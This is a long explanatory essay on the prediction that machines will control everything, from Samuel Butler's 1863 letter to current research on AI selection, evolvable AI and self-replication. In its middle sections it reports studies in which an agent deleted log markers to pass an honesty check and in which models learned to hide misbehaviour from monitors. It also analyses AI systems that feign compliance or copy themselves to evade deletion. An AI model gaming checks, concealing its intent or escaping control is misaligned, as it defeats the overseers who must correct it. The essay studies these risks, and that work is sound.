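# Whether machines will come to control everything

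## What the claim says and where it began

The claim that machines will come to control everything is a prediction that they will take over the decisions people now make, such as what to produce, whom to elect, when to fight and how to spend a day, and that people will have no way to regain control. The claim is much older than the computer, but today it mostly concerns artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that perform tasks which used to need human thought. Academics, AI companies and governments discuss it under the name "loss of control".

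### Butler's letter of 1863

On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* and signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer who later became a novelist. He had read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out in 1859 and had already defended it in the same newspaper. His letter applied Darwin's way of thinking to engines and watches.

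Butler began with how quickly machines had developed. Animals and plants change slowly, whereas machinery had gone from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day, in what he called "these last few ages". He treated machines as a new kingdom of life in which usefulness to people took the place of natural selection. People keep and copy the machines that serve them and drop the rest, so he thought watches might one day replace clocks altogether and leave them as extinct as the great reptiles. He even compared the small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe to a vestigial organ, because it had once been a broad flat foot that kept the heat off the table.

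People make all these improvements themselves, and willingly. Every day they give machines more power and, more importantly, devices for regulating themselves, which Butler expected to be for machines what intellect has been for humans. Machines cannot breed, but people build them, and by 1863 people were already using machines to build other machines. Nobody has to intend the outcome, because people pursue their own interest in better machinery while more of them spend their working lives tending it. Butler gave no figures for this growing dependence. A mill hand who tends a loom is controlled by the mill's owner at least as much as by the loom, so the example proves less about machines than Butler suggested.

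Butler thought people would end up being to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected machines to treat them well, perhaps better than they are treated in their "present wild state". Machines would need people to feed them, repair them and make new ones, much as people need livestock, and people on the whole treat their livestock kindly. To illustrate this dependence, he asked the reader to imagine Britain cut off from the world with all its animals dead. A fearful number of people would die, and he thought machines without people would fare as badly or worse.

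The comfort depends on machines continuing to need people, and Butler contradicted himself on this point. He wrote that people would always be the ones to make machines, but a few sentences later he wrote that machines might eventually acquire reproductive organs of their own, since people have an interest in giving them some. If that happened, machines would lose their reason to treat people kindly.

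His remedy was to destroy every machine at once, without exception. If anyone called this impossible, he replied that the impossibility showed servitude had already begun. This does not follow, because depending on something makes it hard to give up but does not by itself show that it rules us. A city cannot do without its sewers, for example, but that does not mean they control the city.

### Machines as limbs

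Butler also wrote the reply, "Lucubratio Ebria", which *The Press* printed on 29 July 1865 and his *Canterbury Pieces* (1914) reprints. In it he argues that it is a mistake to treat machines as creatures with identities of their own and to expect them to triumph over mankind. He describes a human being as a "machinate mammal", an animal that adds limbs to its body by forethought. His examples include the stick that an ape picked up and that became a lever, the pocket-book in which a gentleman keeps his memory, and the railway train, which he describes as a foot that five hundred people can own at once. On this view, better machines make people more capable and are not rivals that could defeat them.

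If machines are limbs, the worry about control becomes a worry about other people, because whoever owns most of the machines has power over everyone else. Butler went on to say that the real varieties of the human race were now the rich and the poor, because a rich man can attach a steamship to himself and a poor man cannot. He measured the rich in horse-power. He also granted that these limbs shape their owners, since the plough, the ship and the printing press "have made us what we are".

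Both arguments went into *Erewhon*, the satirical novel Butler published anonymously in 1872. Its narrator visits a country whose people destroyed most of their machines long ago, and he translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that set out the reasons. In his 1901 preface, Butler recalled that his 1863 letter was the first part of the novel he wrote, and that a second article, which treated machines "from a different point of view", was the basis of about five of its pages.

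Butler, in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872, called the idea that machines would supplant humanity an "obviously absurd theory", which he had first developed for fun. He said he had put it into the novel to show how easily a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), Joseph Butler's defence of Christianity, which argues from the natural world to religious truth. He wrote to Darwin again on 30 May to say that the new preface put it on record that he had "intended no villainy by the machines".

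He had a motive for these disclaimers, since reviewers had taken the chapters for mockery of Darwin, whom he admired. He had also worked on the argument for years. He expanded it for a London paper, which printed the new version on 1 July 1865, four weeks before the article on limbs appeared in Christchurch, and then rewrote it again for *Erewhon*. He probably enjoyed the argument but did not believe its conclusion. He thought more highly of the ideas in the article on limbs, which by his own account led him to a theory, published in 1877, that he still considered "quite sound" in 1901.

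None of this settles whether the prediction is true, but it does show that the argument is weakest where it relies most, on the resemblance between machines and animals. Butler knew how far a resemblance can mislead. The Cellarius letter was a speculation by the standard he had set out in *The Press* three months earlier. There he described a speculation as dimly making out a remote object from a height, and a theory as looking until one is clear about what one sees.

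### From steam engines to AI

Butler's reply compares machines to limbs, and a limb moves when its owner moves it. Whether the reply still works therefore depends on how far owners direct what their machines do today, and AI systems differ from steam engines in this respect.

The core of such a system is a model, a computer program whose behaviour depends on numbers, often billions of them, that no person wrote. Training sets these numbers. A computer gives the model an example, such as the first half of a sentence, compares the output with the correct continuation, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with an enormous number of examples. In later stages, the model attempts whole tasks, and training uses a score instead of a correct answer. Developers choose the examples and the score, but they do not write the rules that the model ends up following, and they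 often cannot work out those rules from the numbers. A model can therefore score well in training and still pursue ends that its makers or users did not intend. Researchers call such a model misaligned.

A model by itself only turns an input into an output. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions with tools such as a browser or a command line, without a person directing each step. Ordinary software passes the model's output to a tool, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the task ends. Someone who asks an agent to book a holiday sets the goal with one instruction, and the agent may then compare flights, fill in forms and pay.

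### What it means to be in control

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that even long discussions of loss of control seldom say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway, and honest lottery players don't control whether they win, because they can't do so reliably.

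Control in this sense has four requirements. Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. For example, a delivery company whose road is closed has to find another route, delay the parcels or cancel the job. Control also requires a working loop of sensing the situation, deciding, intervening and sensing again, of which an office thermostat is the simplest case.

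The third requirement is enough capacity to deal with whatever happens in the surroundings, which Chin and colleagues, following the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, call requisite variety. A heater that cannot cope with a blizzard lacks this capacity, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Finally, the goals of the parts must be sufficiently aligned with those of the whole. The delivery company needs drivers who want to arrive on time, and it may pay a bonus to encourage this, but a driver's wish to learn the guitar after work makes no difference to it.

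Chin and colleagues define control as a function *f*(*g*, *s*) that takes a goal *g* and a system *s* for reaching it, and returns yes or no. Someone controls a goal if they have a system available that makes the answer yes, so they may control one goal but not another. The delivery company does not steer its trucks, yet it controls whether the parcels arrive. A statement about control must therefore say who has it and at what level. Read strictly, the claim that machines will control everything means that for every goal that matters, at every level, no person or group has a system that works. That is far stronger than the claim that people will lose control of many things.

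People can lose control without any machine gaining it. Courts overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence can no longer reliably find out what happened, but that doesn't put an AI system in charge of justice. Much of the literature instead uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues point out that authors often assume this would deprive humanity of things it cares about, such as a reliable food supply, without showing how.

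Losses of control also differ in how long they last. Stix and colleagues, whose work Chin and colleagues discuss, propose grading them by severity and persistence. An agent that shuts down a company's servers for an afternoon has caused a loss of control, but one far short of permanent rule by machines.

Some writers reject the starting point. Watson and Brezovec (2025) argue that nobody can command a political system or a public debate from outside, only disturb it, and others say that humanity cannot lose control it never had. Chin and colleagues answer that much of the dispute with Watson and Brezovec is about framing, because a government that understands how an economy responds, and can nudge it towards a chosen result, has imperfect control that is still worth having. This answer seems right, but the definition is so broad that a delivery driver's heart attack counts as a loss of control,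 and by the paper's own account such losses have existed for a long time. The prediction that began with Butler needs a narrower definition, in which losing control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop what machines do in important matters.

### What people would lose

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems acquire great power and asks what would then happen to people. He distinguishes three outcomes.

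Power over someone is the ability to make them do what they otherwise would not, and domination is such power when it is illegitimate. A basketball coach has power over the players, but they consent to it and it serves them, so the coach does not dominate them. A scheduling program that could order warehouse staff to work any hours, without regard to their interests and with no way for them to appeal, would dominate them. On some accounts, this would be true even if the program never gave a harsh order, because it would still have the power to give one.

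Bales's second form, incapacitation, is the loss of the power to build a decent life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships and doing something meaningful. A family could lose this power without anyone giving them orders, for example if they couldn't rent a home because every landlord in town used the same screening software and it rejected them.

Disenfranchisement would mean that humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The small-scale equivalent is a town with clean streets and full shops where the residents' votes no longer affect anything. Butler's well-kept horse is disenfranchised in this sense. It eats well and is hardly incapacitated, but it has no say in the farm's future.

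One of the three can occur without the others, and an argument for expecting one may not support the others. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is speculative. He guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he expects people to act against the risk.

### Sudden takeover and gradual loss

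Any of these conditions could come about in more than one way. In a takeover, AI systems seize power against people's wishes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such abrupt scenarios with a slower one, in which AI replaces human labour and thought bit by bit until people have little influence over the economy, culture and the state. The owner of a family firm could likewise lose control suddenly, if a manager forges her signature and locks her out of the building, or slowly, if she lets him run a little more of the business each year until she no longer understands the accounts.

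A takeover by machines and a gradual loss of human control call for different evidence. A takeover requires AI systems that seek power and can overcome resistance, so the case for it depends on what such systems would pursue and what they could do. Gradual loss requires neither, only that handing over each task looks sensible to whoever does it, and there may never be a point at which anyone could see what was happening and refuse. Butler's letter describes a gradual loss, without a machine revolt.

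A gradual handover of control could also give AI systems the means to seize power suddenly. Bales reports that people who take the possibility of a successful seizure seriously do so partly because they expect humans to have placed AI systems throughout the economy and the armed forces by then.

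## Whether selection among machines would favour those that escape human control

In Butler's letter, people keep the machines that serve them and discard the rest. Recent writers ask what would happen if some machines were harder to discard. If AI systems multiply, the ones that resist being switched off may become the most common, even though nobody designed or wanted them. That would be natural selection, and writers disagree about whether it can work this way on AI while people still decide which systems to build.

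### From three conditions to selfish machines

Natural selection can act on any population, with or without genes, that meets three conditions the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must differ in their bodies or behaviour, the differences must affect their survival and reproduction, and offspring must tend to inherit whatever made their parents succeed. When a patient takes an antibiotic, for example, the few bacteria that tolerate the drug survive and pass the tolerance on, until most of the bacteria in the infection tolerate it.

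Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all three conditions for natural selection: variation, retention and differential fitness. Agents will differ because companies, armies and private users will adapt them to different jobs and set different limits on them. New agents will resemble old ones because developers often modify an existing version, and even models trained from scratch reuse designs and data that worked before. People will also adopt and imitate some agents more than others. Hendrycks compares this with web browsers. Internet Explorer lost users to rivals such as Chrome until Microsoft discontinued it in 2022, and Microsoft's replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

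He supports the comparison using the Price equation, a formula for how the average of a trait changes between generations. If copying is faithful, the change equals the covariance between the trait and the number of copies each individual leaves, divided by the average number of copies. So a trait spreads if individuals with more of it leave more copies. The formula includes neither genes nor the reason some individuals leave more copies than others.

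Hendrycks then argues that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, intentionally or not. A lion that kills a rival's cubs can mate with their mother sooner, so the habit spreads without the lion planning it. In his example for AI, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options and will sometimes do better, so it spreads. An agent deeply embedded in a firm's daily work will outlast one that anybody can unplug, and an agent that only seems useful may sell as well as a useful one. Hendrycks expects these traits to build up quickly, because many generations of AI could pass within one human generation.

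However, selection would favour selfish agents only if selfishness made them more likely to be copied. An agent whose behaviour gets its owner taken to court may never have a successor. Hendrycks also points to the history of AI, in which developers moved from programs with explicit rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to models whose workings they can barely interpret, because those models performed better. This shows that developers will trade some control for performance, but not that systems which resist their owners outsell those which obey them.

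### The reply from domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, since dogs vary in temperament, puppies take after their parents, and breeders let some dogs have more puppies than others. Yet many breeds are meek and obedient, because people often kill dogs that attack them or prevent those dogs from breeding.

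Populations that meet Lewontin's minimum conditions can still evolve in very different ways, so the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith treats Darwinian evolution as a matter of degree. He places populations along several dimensions, such as how faithfully individuals copy themselves, whether small changes in design bring small changes in success, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Most computer viruses are a marginal case because they multiply but do not mutate.

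Boudry and Friederich place AI far from the typical case. Developers borrow freely from rival lines, so lines of descent merge, and they often replace a whole design at once, whereas living things change in small steps. Most importantly, people have some idea of what a change will do, and they decide which results to keep. Hendrycks had set this last point aside because the difference between natural and artificial selection has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference does not affect whether Lewontin's conditions are met. But they argue that selfishness is common in the wild because selection there is blind, so we cannot infer that animals will be selfish when their breeders want something else.

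Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. House cats are at best half domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated by this test, because companies decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. Domesticated systems can still be dangerous, since some people breed fighting dogs and an army could breed AI for killing.

Competition between companies might still push safety aside, but Boudry and Friederich reply that it has not done so in aviation. Airlines compete partly on their safety records, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to the bankruptcy of Pan Am. They make a similar case for nuclear power but admit that AI can fail in many more ways and that its makers understand it less well. Another weakness of the comparison is that air crashes are public, so passengers and regulators know which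 airline to avoid, while buyers of an AI system get no such warning about a tendency it shows only when nobody is checking.

Domesticated animals that regain control of their own reproduction go feral. The equivalent for AI would be systems that copy themselves without human supervision, vary from copy to copy, and compete for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that this would be a grave danger. They add that very intelligent systems might plan their own evolution, in which case selection would not be blind even then. Either way, people would no longer choose which machines come next.

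### Who sets the test

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels reopened the argument in April 2026 with *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. *Evolvable AI* distinguishes two settings, much as Boudry and Friederich do. In a breeder setting, people set the criterion for success and control reproduction, while in an ecosystem setting, systems copy themselves and which of them persist depends on their surroundings.

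Programmers have long worked with both centrally run selection and selection among programs that copy themselves. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces self-copying programs back to one called Darwin, which ran at Bell Labs in 1961. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm selects centrally, in separate generations. Self-copying programs have no such central step. Each program must meet the conditions for survival or cease to exist, and those that last longer tend to copy themselves more often.

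Tierra is the standard example of this open kind of evolution. It is a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Its designer did not score the programs, but parasites evolved, then parasites that lived off those parasites, as well as deception and arms races. Tierra ran in a sandbox, a sealed area of a computer, so people could still switch it off.

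In the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, coding agents rewrite their own code. The system picks an agent from an archive, uses a language model to produce a changed version, and tests the result. The tests come from SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of coding exercises. Success on them largely determines which agents have descendants. Müller and colleagues think such techniques bring AI closer to an ecosystem setting. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, disagrees, because people chose the tests.

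Boudry is right that the breeders set the criterion, but setting it does not guarantee the result they want. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, describe a descendant in the Darwin Gödel Machine that was evaluated for hallucinated tool use, meaning claims to have used tools that it had not used. The check was meant to select for honest reports, but the agent got a perfect score by removing the log markers that the check relied on.

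Lo and Zhao also built a mathematical model of this kind of failure, in which an agent produces variants of itself and keeps the one that a faulty evaluator scores highest. The agent's score keeps improving while its behaviour settles on the wrong target, and producing more variants gets it there sooner. Müller and colleagues also worry about how fast AI could evolve, since it can pass on what it has learned and redesign itself. The same model gives an idea of how much these abilities could matter. After a simulated change in the environment, a population that relied on selection alone took about 145 generations to recover 99% of its lost growth. It took 22 if individuals passed on what they learned, and about 6 if they also tried out one variant of themselves per generation. These figures depend on inputs that Lo and Zhao chose, including a starting population in which only one individual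 in 10,000 was already adapted, and they did not measure any real AI system.

### Why imperfect control can breed evasion

People would presumably try to delete a variant that copied itself against their wishes. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the paper from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warns that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that help a system escape that control, just as antibiotics and pesticides have produced resistant bacteria and pests.

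As an invented example, suppose that one AI system in a hundred belongs to a variant that leaves an average of 1.1 copies of itself per generation, while every other system leaves one. The ratio of the variant to the others starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. It reaches 1 to 1 after about 48 generations, because 1.1 to the power of 48 is roughly 99.

Now suppose people find and delete a share *x* of the variant's copies in every generation. Its growth factor falls to 1.1 × (1 − *x*), which is below 1 when *x* is more than about 9%. Deleting a tenth of the copies in each generation is therefore enough to make the variant die out, even though nine in ten escape deletion each time.

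The result changes if the variant comes in two subtypes that pass on their difference. Suppose the sweeps catch half of the common subtype but only 5% of a rare one that starts as 1% of the variant. Each generation, the common subtype shrinks to 0.55 times its size, while the rare one grows to 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 times its size. After eight generations the variant as a whole has shrunk by almost 98%, so the campaign would look like a success to anyone watching the total, but most of the survivors belong to the subtype that the sweeps miss. At that rate, this subtype would make up half of the whole population after about 209 generations.

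This supports the warning about escape, but it also shows that control need not be perfect. If people caught slightly more than 9% of the rare subtype, it too would die out. The required share rises with the speed of copying, to 50% for a variant that doubles in each generation and 90% for one that multiplies tenfold. Müller and colleagues therefore exaggerate less when they demand "absolute and complete" control of software that copies itself quickly. The calculation also assumes that people never improve their methods and that a subtype which can hide already exists, since otherwise selection would have nothing to favour.

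Harsher punishment does not necessarily help either. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models inspectors who judge which AI systems serve people and reduce the copying of those that seem to serve only themselves. Real compliance reduces a system's growth. A selfish system can avoid the penalty by spending resources to look compliant or to copy itself through channels outside human control. The inspectors also sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake.

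In their numerical example, complying reduces a system's growth by 10%, only looking compliant reduces it by 15%, and escaping reduces it by 20%. Inspectors are wrong one time in ten. Openly selfish systems grow fastest when the penalty is 10%, and compliant ones when it is 30%. When it is 90%, systems that only look compliant grow fastest, keeping 85% of their full growth, against 82% for those that really comply. Compliant systems grow fastest only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Above that range, mistaken punishments slow them so much that systems that only look compliant outgrow them.

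The upper limit on the penalty is (*k* − *c*) / (*ε*(1 − *c*)), where *c* is the cost of compliance, *k* the cost of the less costly way to evade it, and *ε* the inspectors' error rate. With these costs, the limit is above 100% if inspectors are wrong less than about 5.6% of the time, so no penalty they impose can be too harsh. Better inspection therefore solves the problem of excessive penalties, which raising penalties makes worse. But if evasion costs less than compliance, no penalty works.

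Lo and Zhao present such thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, and nobody knows the real costs. At least one real case resembles the model. Lo and Zhao cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. When training penalised misbehaviour that showed up in this reasoning, models under strong pressure learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of giving it up.

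Müller and colleagues add that people breed livestock for traits such as milk yield and fine wool, which don't help the animals escape human control. People select AI for intelligence, which could help a system notice a test, deceive the people overseeing it and escape. Yet a system would not need human-level intelligence to do harm, since even the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates the mammals it infects.

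### Boudry's commentary and the authors' reply

In July 2026 the same journal published a commentary by Boudry, *Domesticated, not feral*, and a reply by the three authors. Boudry agreed that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a serious threat, but he called their view of how close it is "overstated", and he gives fuller reasons in his essay.

Boudry argues that a desire to dominate does not come with intelligence. His example is chess computers, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades. They now far outplay every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire to dominate would have to be programmed or arise over thousands of generations of blind selection. He regards the rival argument, that almost any goal would give a capable system reasons to protect itself, as weak and speculative.

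Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and such tests are bad at finding rare catastrophic failures. This seems the better argument. A chess program has no information about the people who test it, so it can't use its skill to influence them, but a general-purpose agent that can read its own test code may be able to, as the agent that removed the log markers showed.

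Another disagreement concerns the effect of having many breeders. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose makers have published its weights, the numbers set during training. Müller and colleagues wrote that this looks more like ecology than husbandry, with some users selecting for engagement and others for the ability to get past filters. Boudry replies that medieval crops and dogs also had thousands of breeders with different preferences, and that this variety makes it less likely that all AI will evolve towards one selfish type. He counts criminals who breed AI for attacks as breeders too, and attributes the harm to their intentions, as with tobacco companies that design addictive cigarettes.

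This answers the claim that selection has become blind, but it is weaker evidence that people will stay in control. If a criminal breeds agents that survive deletion, those agents are outside everyone else's control from the start, and they already have the trait they would need to survive without the criminal. Human selection could therefore be most of what turns AI feral.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Boudry attributes most of the deceptive behaviour seen in language models to their skill at continuing a story. A model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI writes what a rogue AI would write. Companies then retrain models that deceive, so deception lowers a model's chances of having successors. Müller and colleagues reply that deception, whatever its origin, gives a system leverage over people, which the system could use to gain the ability to copy itself with inherited variation.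 Retraining works only against deception that somebody notices, and Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for revealing its intent to cheat can teach it to hide that intent and keep cheating.

On timing, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other machines. They concede that evolution did not produce this ability, but say it makes a move to the ecosystem setting possible. If so, only one part of that setting exists so far. The copies would also have to differ in heritable ways and keep copying themselves for many generations while people tried to remove them.

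Boudry thinks that some AI will probably go feral one day, by accident or because somebody releases it. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has run for decades without a catastrophe. He would use well-behaved AI to hunt the feral kind. He also notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He mentions humans as an exception, since they drove several large animals to extinction. But those animals were not intelligent, whereas feral AI would have to compete with tame AI. Müller and colleagues had described a different danger, in which self-copying systems never attack anyone but gradually take resources that people need to survive.

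Müller and colleagues had also warned of a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for a very long time, and that AI has no such history. They say he misread them, and that they meant people already knew before the pandemic how new diseases reach humans, and tighter rules could have made such spread less likely.

Last, they argue from precaution. They quote the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage, and conclude that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. The Declaration does not go that far, because it covers only cost-effective measures, and whether a measure is cost-effective depends partly on how likely the damage is. The two sides are closer on policy than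 this suggests, since Boudry also thinks that self-replicating agents in the wild should probably be illegal.

### Selection for mutual dependence

Selection might also favour machines that are good for people. Butler hoped for this because the machines he imagined could not exist without human help. Lo and Zhao test the idea and find that dependence alone is not enough to make selection favour helpful machines. If a line of AI systems makes humanity richer, every other line benefits, including those that contributed nothing. Those lines keep the resources they would have used to help, so they outcompete the helpful line.

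Helpfulness can spread among AI systems if people reward it specifically. Systems of the same line share software and hardware, so one fault can bring many of them down at once. If people then restart the lines that have served them well, having helped makes a line more likely to recover. This works only if people can tell which systems helped and the systems depend enough on people for their recovery. A line that can restart some of its own systems gains less from having been helpful, and if its capacity to do so is large enough compared with people's, selection favours giving no help at all. People also have to take the trouble to check which systems helped, though anyone who leaves this to others gets the same benefits.

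Even then, selection may favour too little help to keep the human population from shrinking. In one set of 1,000 simulations with the same starting conditions, people came out ahead in 52%, and the differences between runs were due to chance. In one run with few early failures, the AI population grew quickly and the human population declined, while in another with more failures people had time to catch up.

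If people and machines became completely dependent on each other, they might stop being separate competitors. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg proposed in 2025 that humans and AI could come to function as one integrated individual, with selection acting on the whole (quoted in Complexity Digest, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, 2025).

Biologists call such a merger a major transition. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* gives the test that John Maynard Smith and Szathmáry proposed in 1995. A merger passes if things that could once reproduce alone can afterwards do so only as parts of a larger unit. The cells of animals and plants most likely began this way, when a bacterium and another single-celled organism joined. Humans and AI do not pass the test today, because people can have children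 without AI.

After a merger, selection would tend to weed out AI that ruins its human half, since the two would succeed or fail together. But people would not necessarily be in charge. A press release on the science news service idw notes that in many earlier transitions the parts lost their autonomy, although the result was more complex and stable forms of life. People inside such a unit might do well and still have no say, a condition Bales calls disenfranchisement. The release also says that the outcome depends less on the technology than on how governments and other institutions shape the relationship. Szathmáry and his co-authors, by contrast, fear a transition in which AI replaces or dominates humans.

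### What a shift to open evolution would look like

Both sides of the July exchange agree that open evolution would be dangerous, so it matters how people would notice it starting. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators check AI systems for five properties: the ability to start new copies without a person; parts such as prompts, memories or code that pass from one copy to the next; ways of changing those parts; some pressure that favours certain versions; and access to the outside world through tools such as browsers or cloud computing. They also want developers to keep lineage records showing which version each agent came from and what changed.

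The checklist identifies systems that could evolve, but not who is selecting among them. Rana and Singh count test scores as a selection pressure, so a closely supervised breeding programme could have most of the five properties. An agent that escapes once, or a computer worm that spreads in identical copies, is not evidence of open evolution either, because nothing changes from one generation to the next.

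The evidence would have to come from following a population over time. One sign would be a variant becoming more common although no person or organisation had chosen to run more of it. A stronger sign would be the same deletion method working less and less well, with lineage records showing that the decline was due to a change the survivors had inherited. In the calculation with two subtypes, the first sweep removes about half of the variant's copies, and the fifteenth removes less than 6%.

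## How far machines could do without people

An AI system that evaded every attempt to delete it would still run on computers that people build, power and repair. Butler hoped this kind of need would make machines treat people kindly. How long the need lasts depends on how much of the work machines can take over. Keeping AI going means copying the software, designing better versions, making the hardware, supplying electricity and mending whatever breaks. Machines are much further along with copying and design than with the rest.

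### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

People long doubted that a machine could copy itself. No number of cars can make a car factory, so it seemed that machines could only produce things simpler than themselves. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath 1982), the proceedings of a NASA summer study, also discusses a more technical objection. To copy itself, a machine needs a description of itself. But the description is part of the machine, so the description would have to contain a description of itself, and so on without end.

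The mathematician John von Neumann worked out an answer from the late 1940s onwards, and *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) explains it step by step. Von Neumann's machine has a constructor, which reads a description and builds whatever it specifies from loose parts. It also has a copier, which duplicates a description without interpreting it, and a controller, which determines when the constructor and the copier act. The machine carries a tape that describes all three.

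When the machine reproduces, the controller first has the copier make two copies of the tape. The constructor follows one copy to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases the machine, which can now reproduce in the same way. This avoids the endless regress because the tape does not have to describe itself. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates its marks without interpreting them. A sentence can use the same trick: *Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows this instruction writes the same sentence again.

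The scheme also allows evolution. Suppose the machine has a drill, which the tape describes too. A random change to the part of the tape about the constructor, copier or controller makes the offspring sterile, but a change to the part about the drill gives the offspring a different drill, which it passes on to its own offspring. Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain size can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make machines as complex as themselves or more so.

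He imagined his machine floating in a sea of spare parts. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one the tape calls for, and throws it back if it isn't. Freitas and Gilbreath point out that much of the work of copying is already done, because the machine finds exactly the finished parts it needs. The more finished the parts, the less impressive it is that the machine can copy itself. In their extreme example, a robot "reproduces" by putting a fuse into another robot that is complete except for the fuse.

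Software that copies itself is close to this extreme. As Zhang and colleagues note, copying a file requires an operating system that is not in the file. In von Neumann's terms, the file is only the tape, and the computer provides everything else. An AI model that sends its weights to a second server therefore reproduces much as a recipe does when someone photocopies it. Data centres are its sea of parts, and people built all of them.

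### How well AI models can copy themselves

Even this limited kind of copying takes skill if nobody helps. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has a set of 20 tests called RepliBench for the skills a model would need to spread across the internet. The model would have to get hold of its own weights, obtain computing power, install a copy there and keep the copy running. One task requires it to pass the identity checks used by financial services, and another requires it to buy computing time from a cloud provider. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded on them less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by summer 2025.

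A model would have to do all these things in a row, so improvement at each stage has a much larger effect on its chance of completing them all. A model with a 5% chance at each of four independent stages would get through all four about once in 160,000 attempts, while one with a 60% chance at each would do so about once in eight. These numbers are only an illustration, since the real stages are not equally hard. The best models did well at obtaining computing power and money but struggled to install copies and keep access to the machines.

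The tests are also simplified, and in the real world a model would have to stay undetected. The AI Security Institute therefore thought models were unlikely to succeed outside controlled settings, and it had seen no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to copy itself. It tested models released up to October 2025, so its figures probably understate what current models can do. Müller and colleagues cite self-copying experiments, including one from 2026 in which the copying was unauthorised.

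However good models become at copying themselves, each copy gains only the use of a computer. Somebody has to pay for the electricity and replace failed disks, and the computer's owner can turn it off. Copies on thousands of computers would be much harder to remove, but each would still depend on people to keep its computer running.

### Whether AI can design its own successors

The classic argument that machines could take over design comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good, a British mathematician, had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking team. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.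 Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He still favored building one, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on doing so soon.

The argument also requires that machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Suppose the first redesign adds one unit of ability, and each later redesign adds a fixed multiple *r* of the previous gain. If *r* is 0.5, the gains are 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their total never exceeds 2. If *r* is 0.9, the limit is 10. Ability grows without limit only if *r* is at least 1, and the definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not determine *r*.

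Experiments with self-improving AI have so far looked more like the cases below 1. Zhang and colleagues report that when models criticise and revise their own answers, improvement levels off after a few rounds. Without an outside check on whether an answer is right, models often fail to correct their own reasoning, and their revisions sometimes make it worse. Models trained on the output of earlier models can also degrade from one generation to the next. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on tests that people devised. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own ability to improve, as opposed to its performance on particular tasks.

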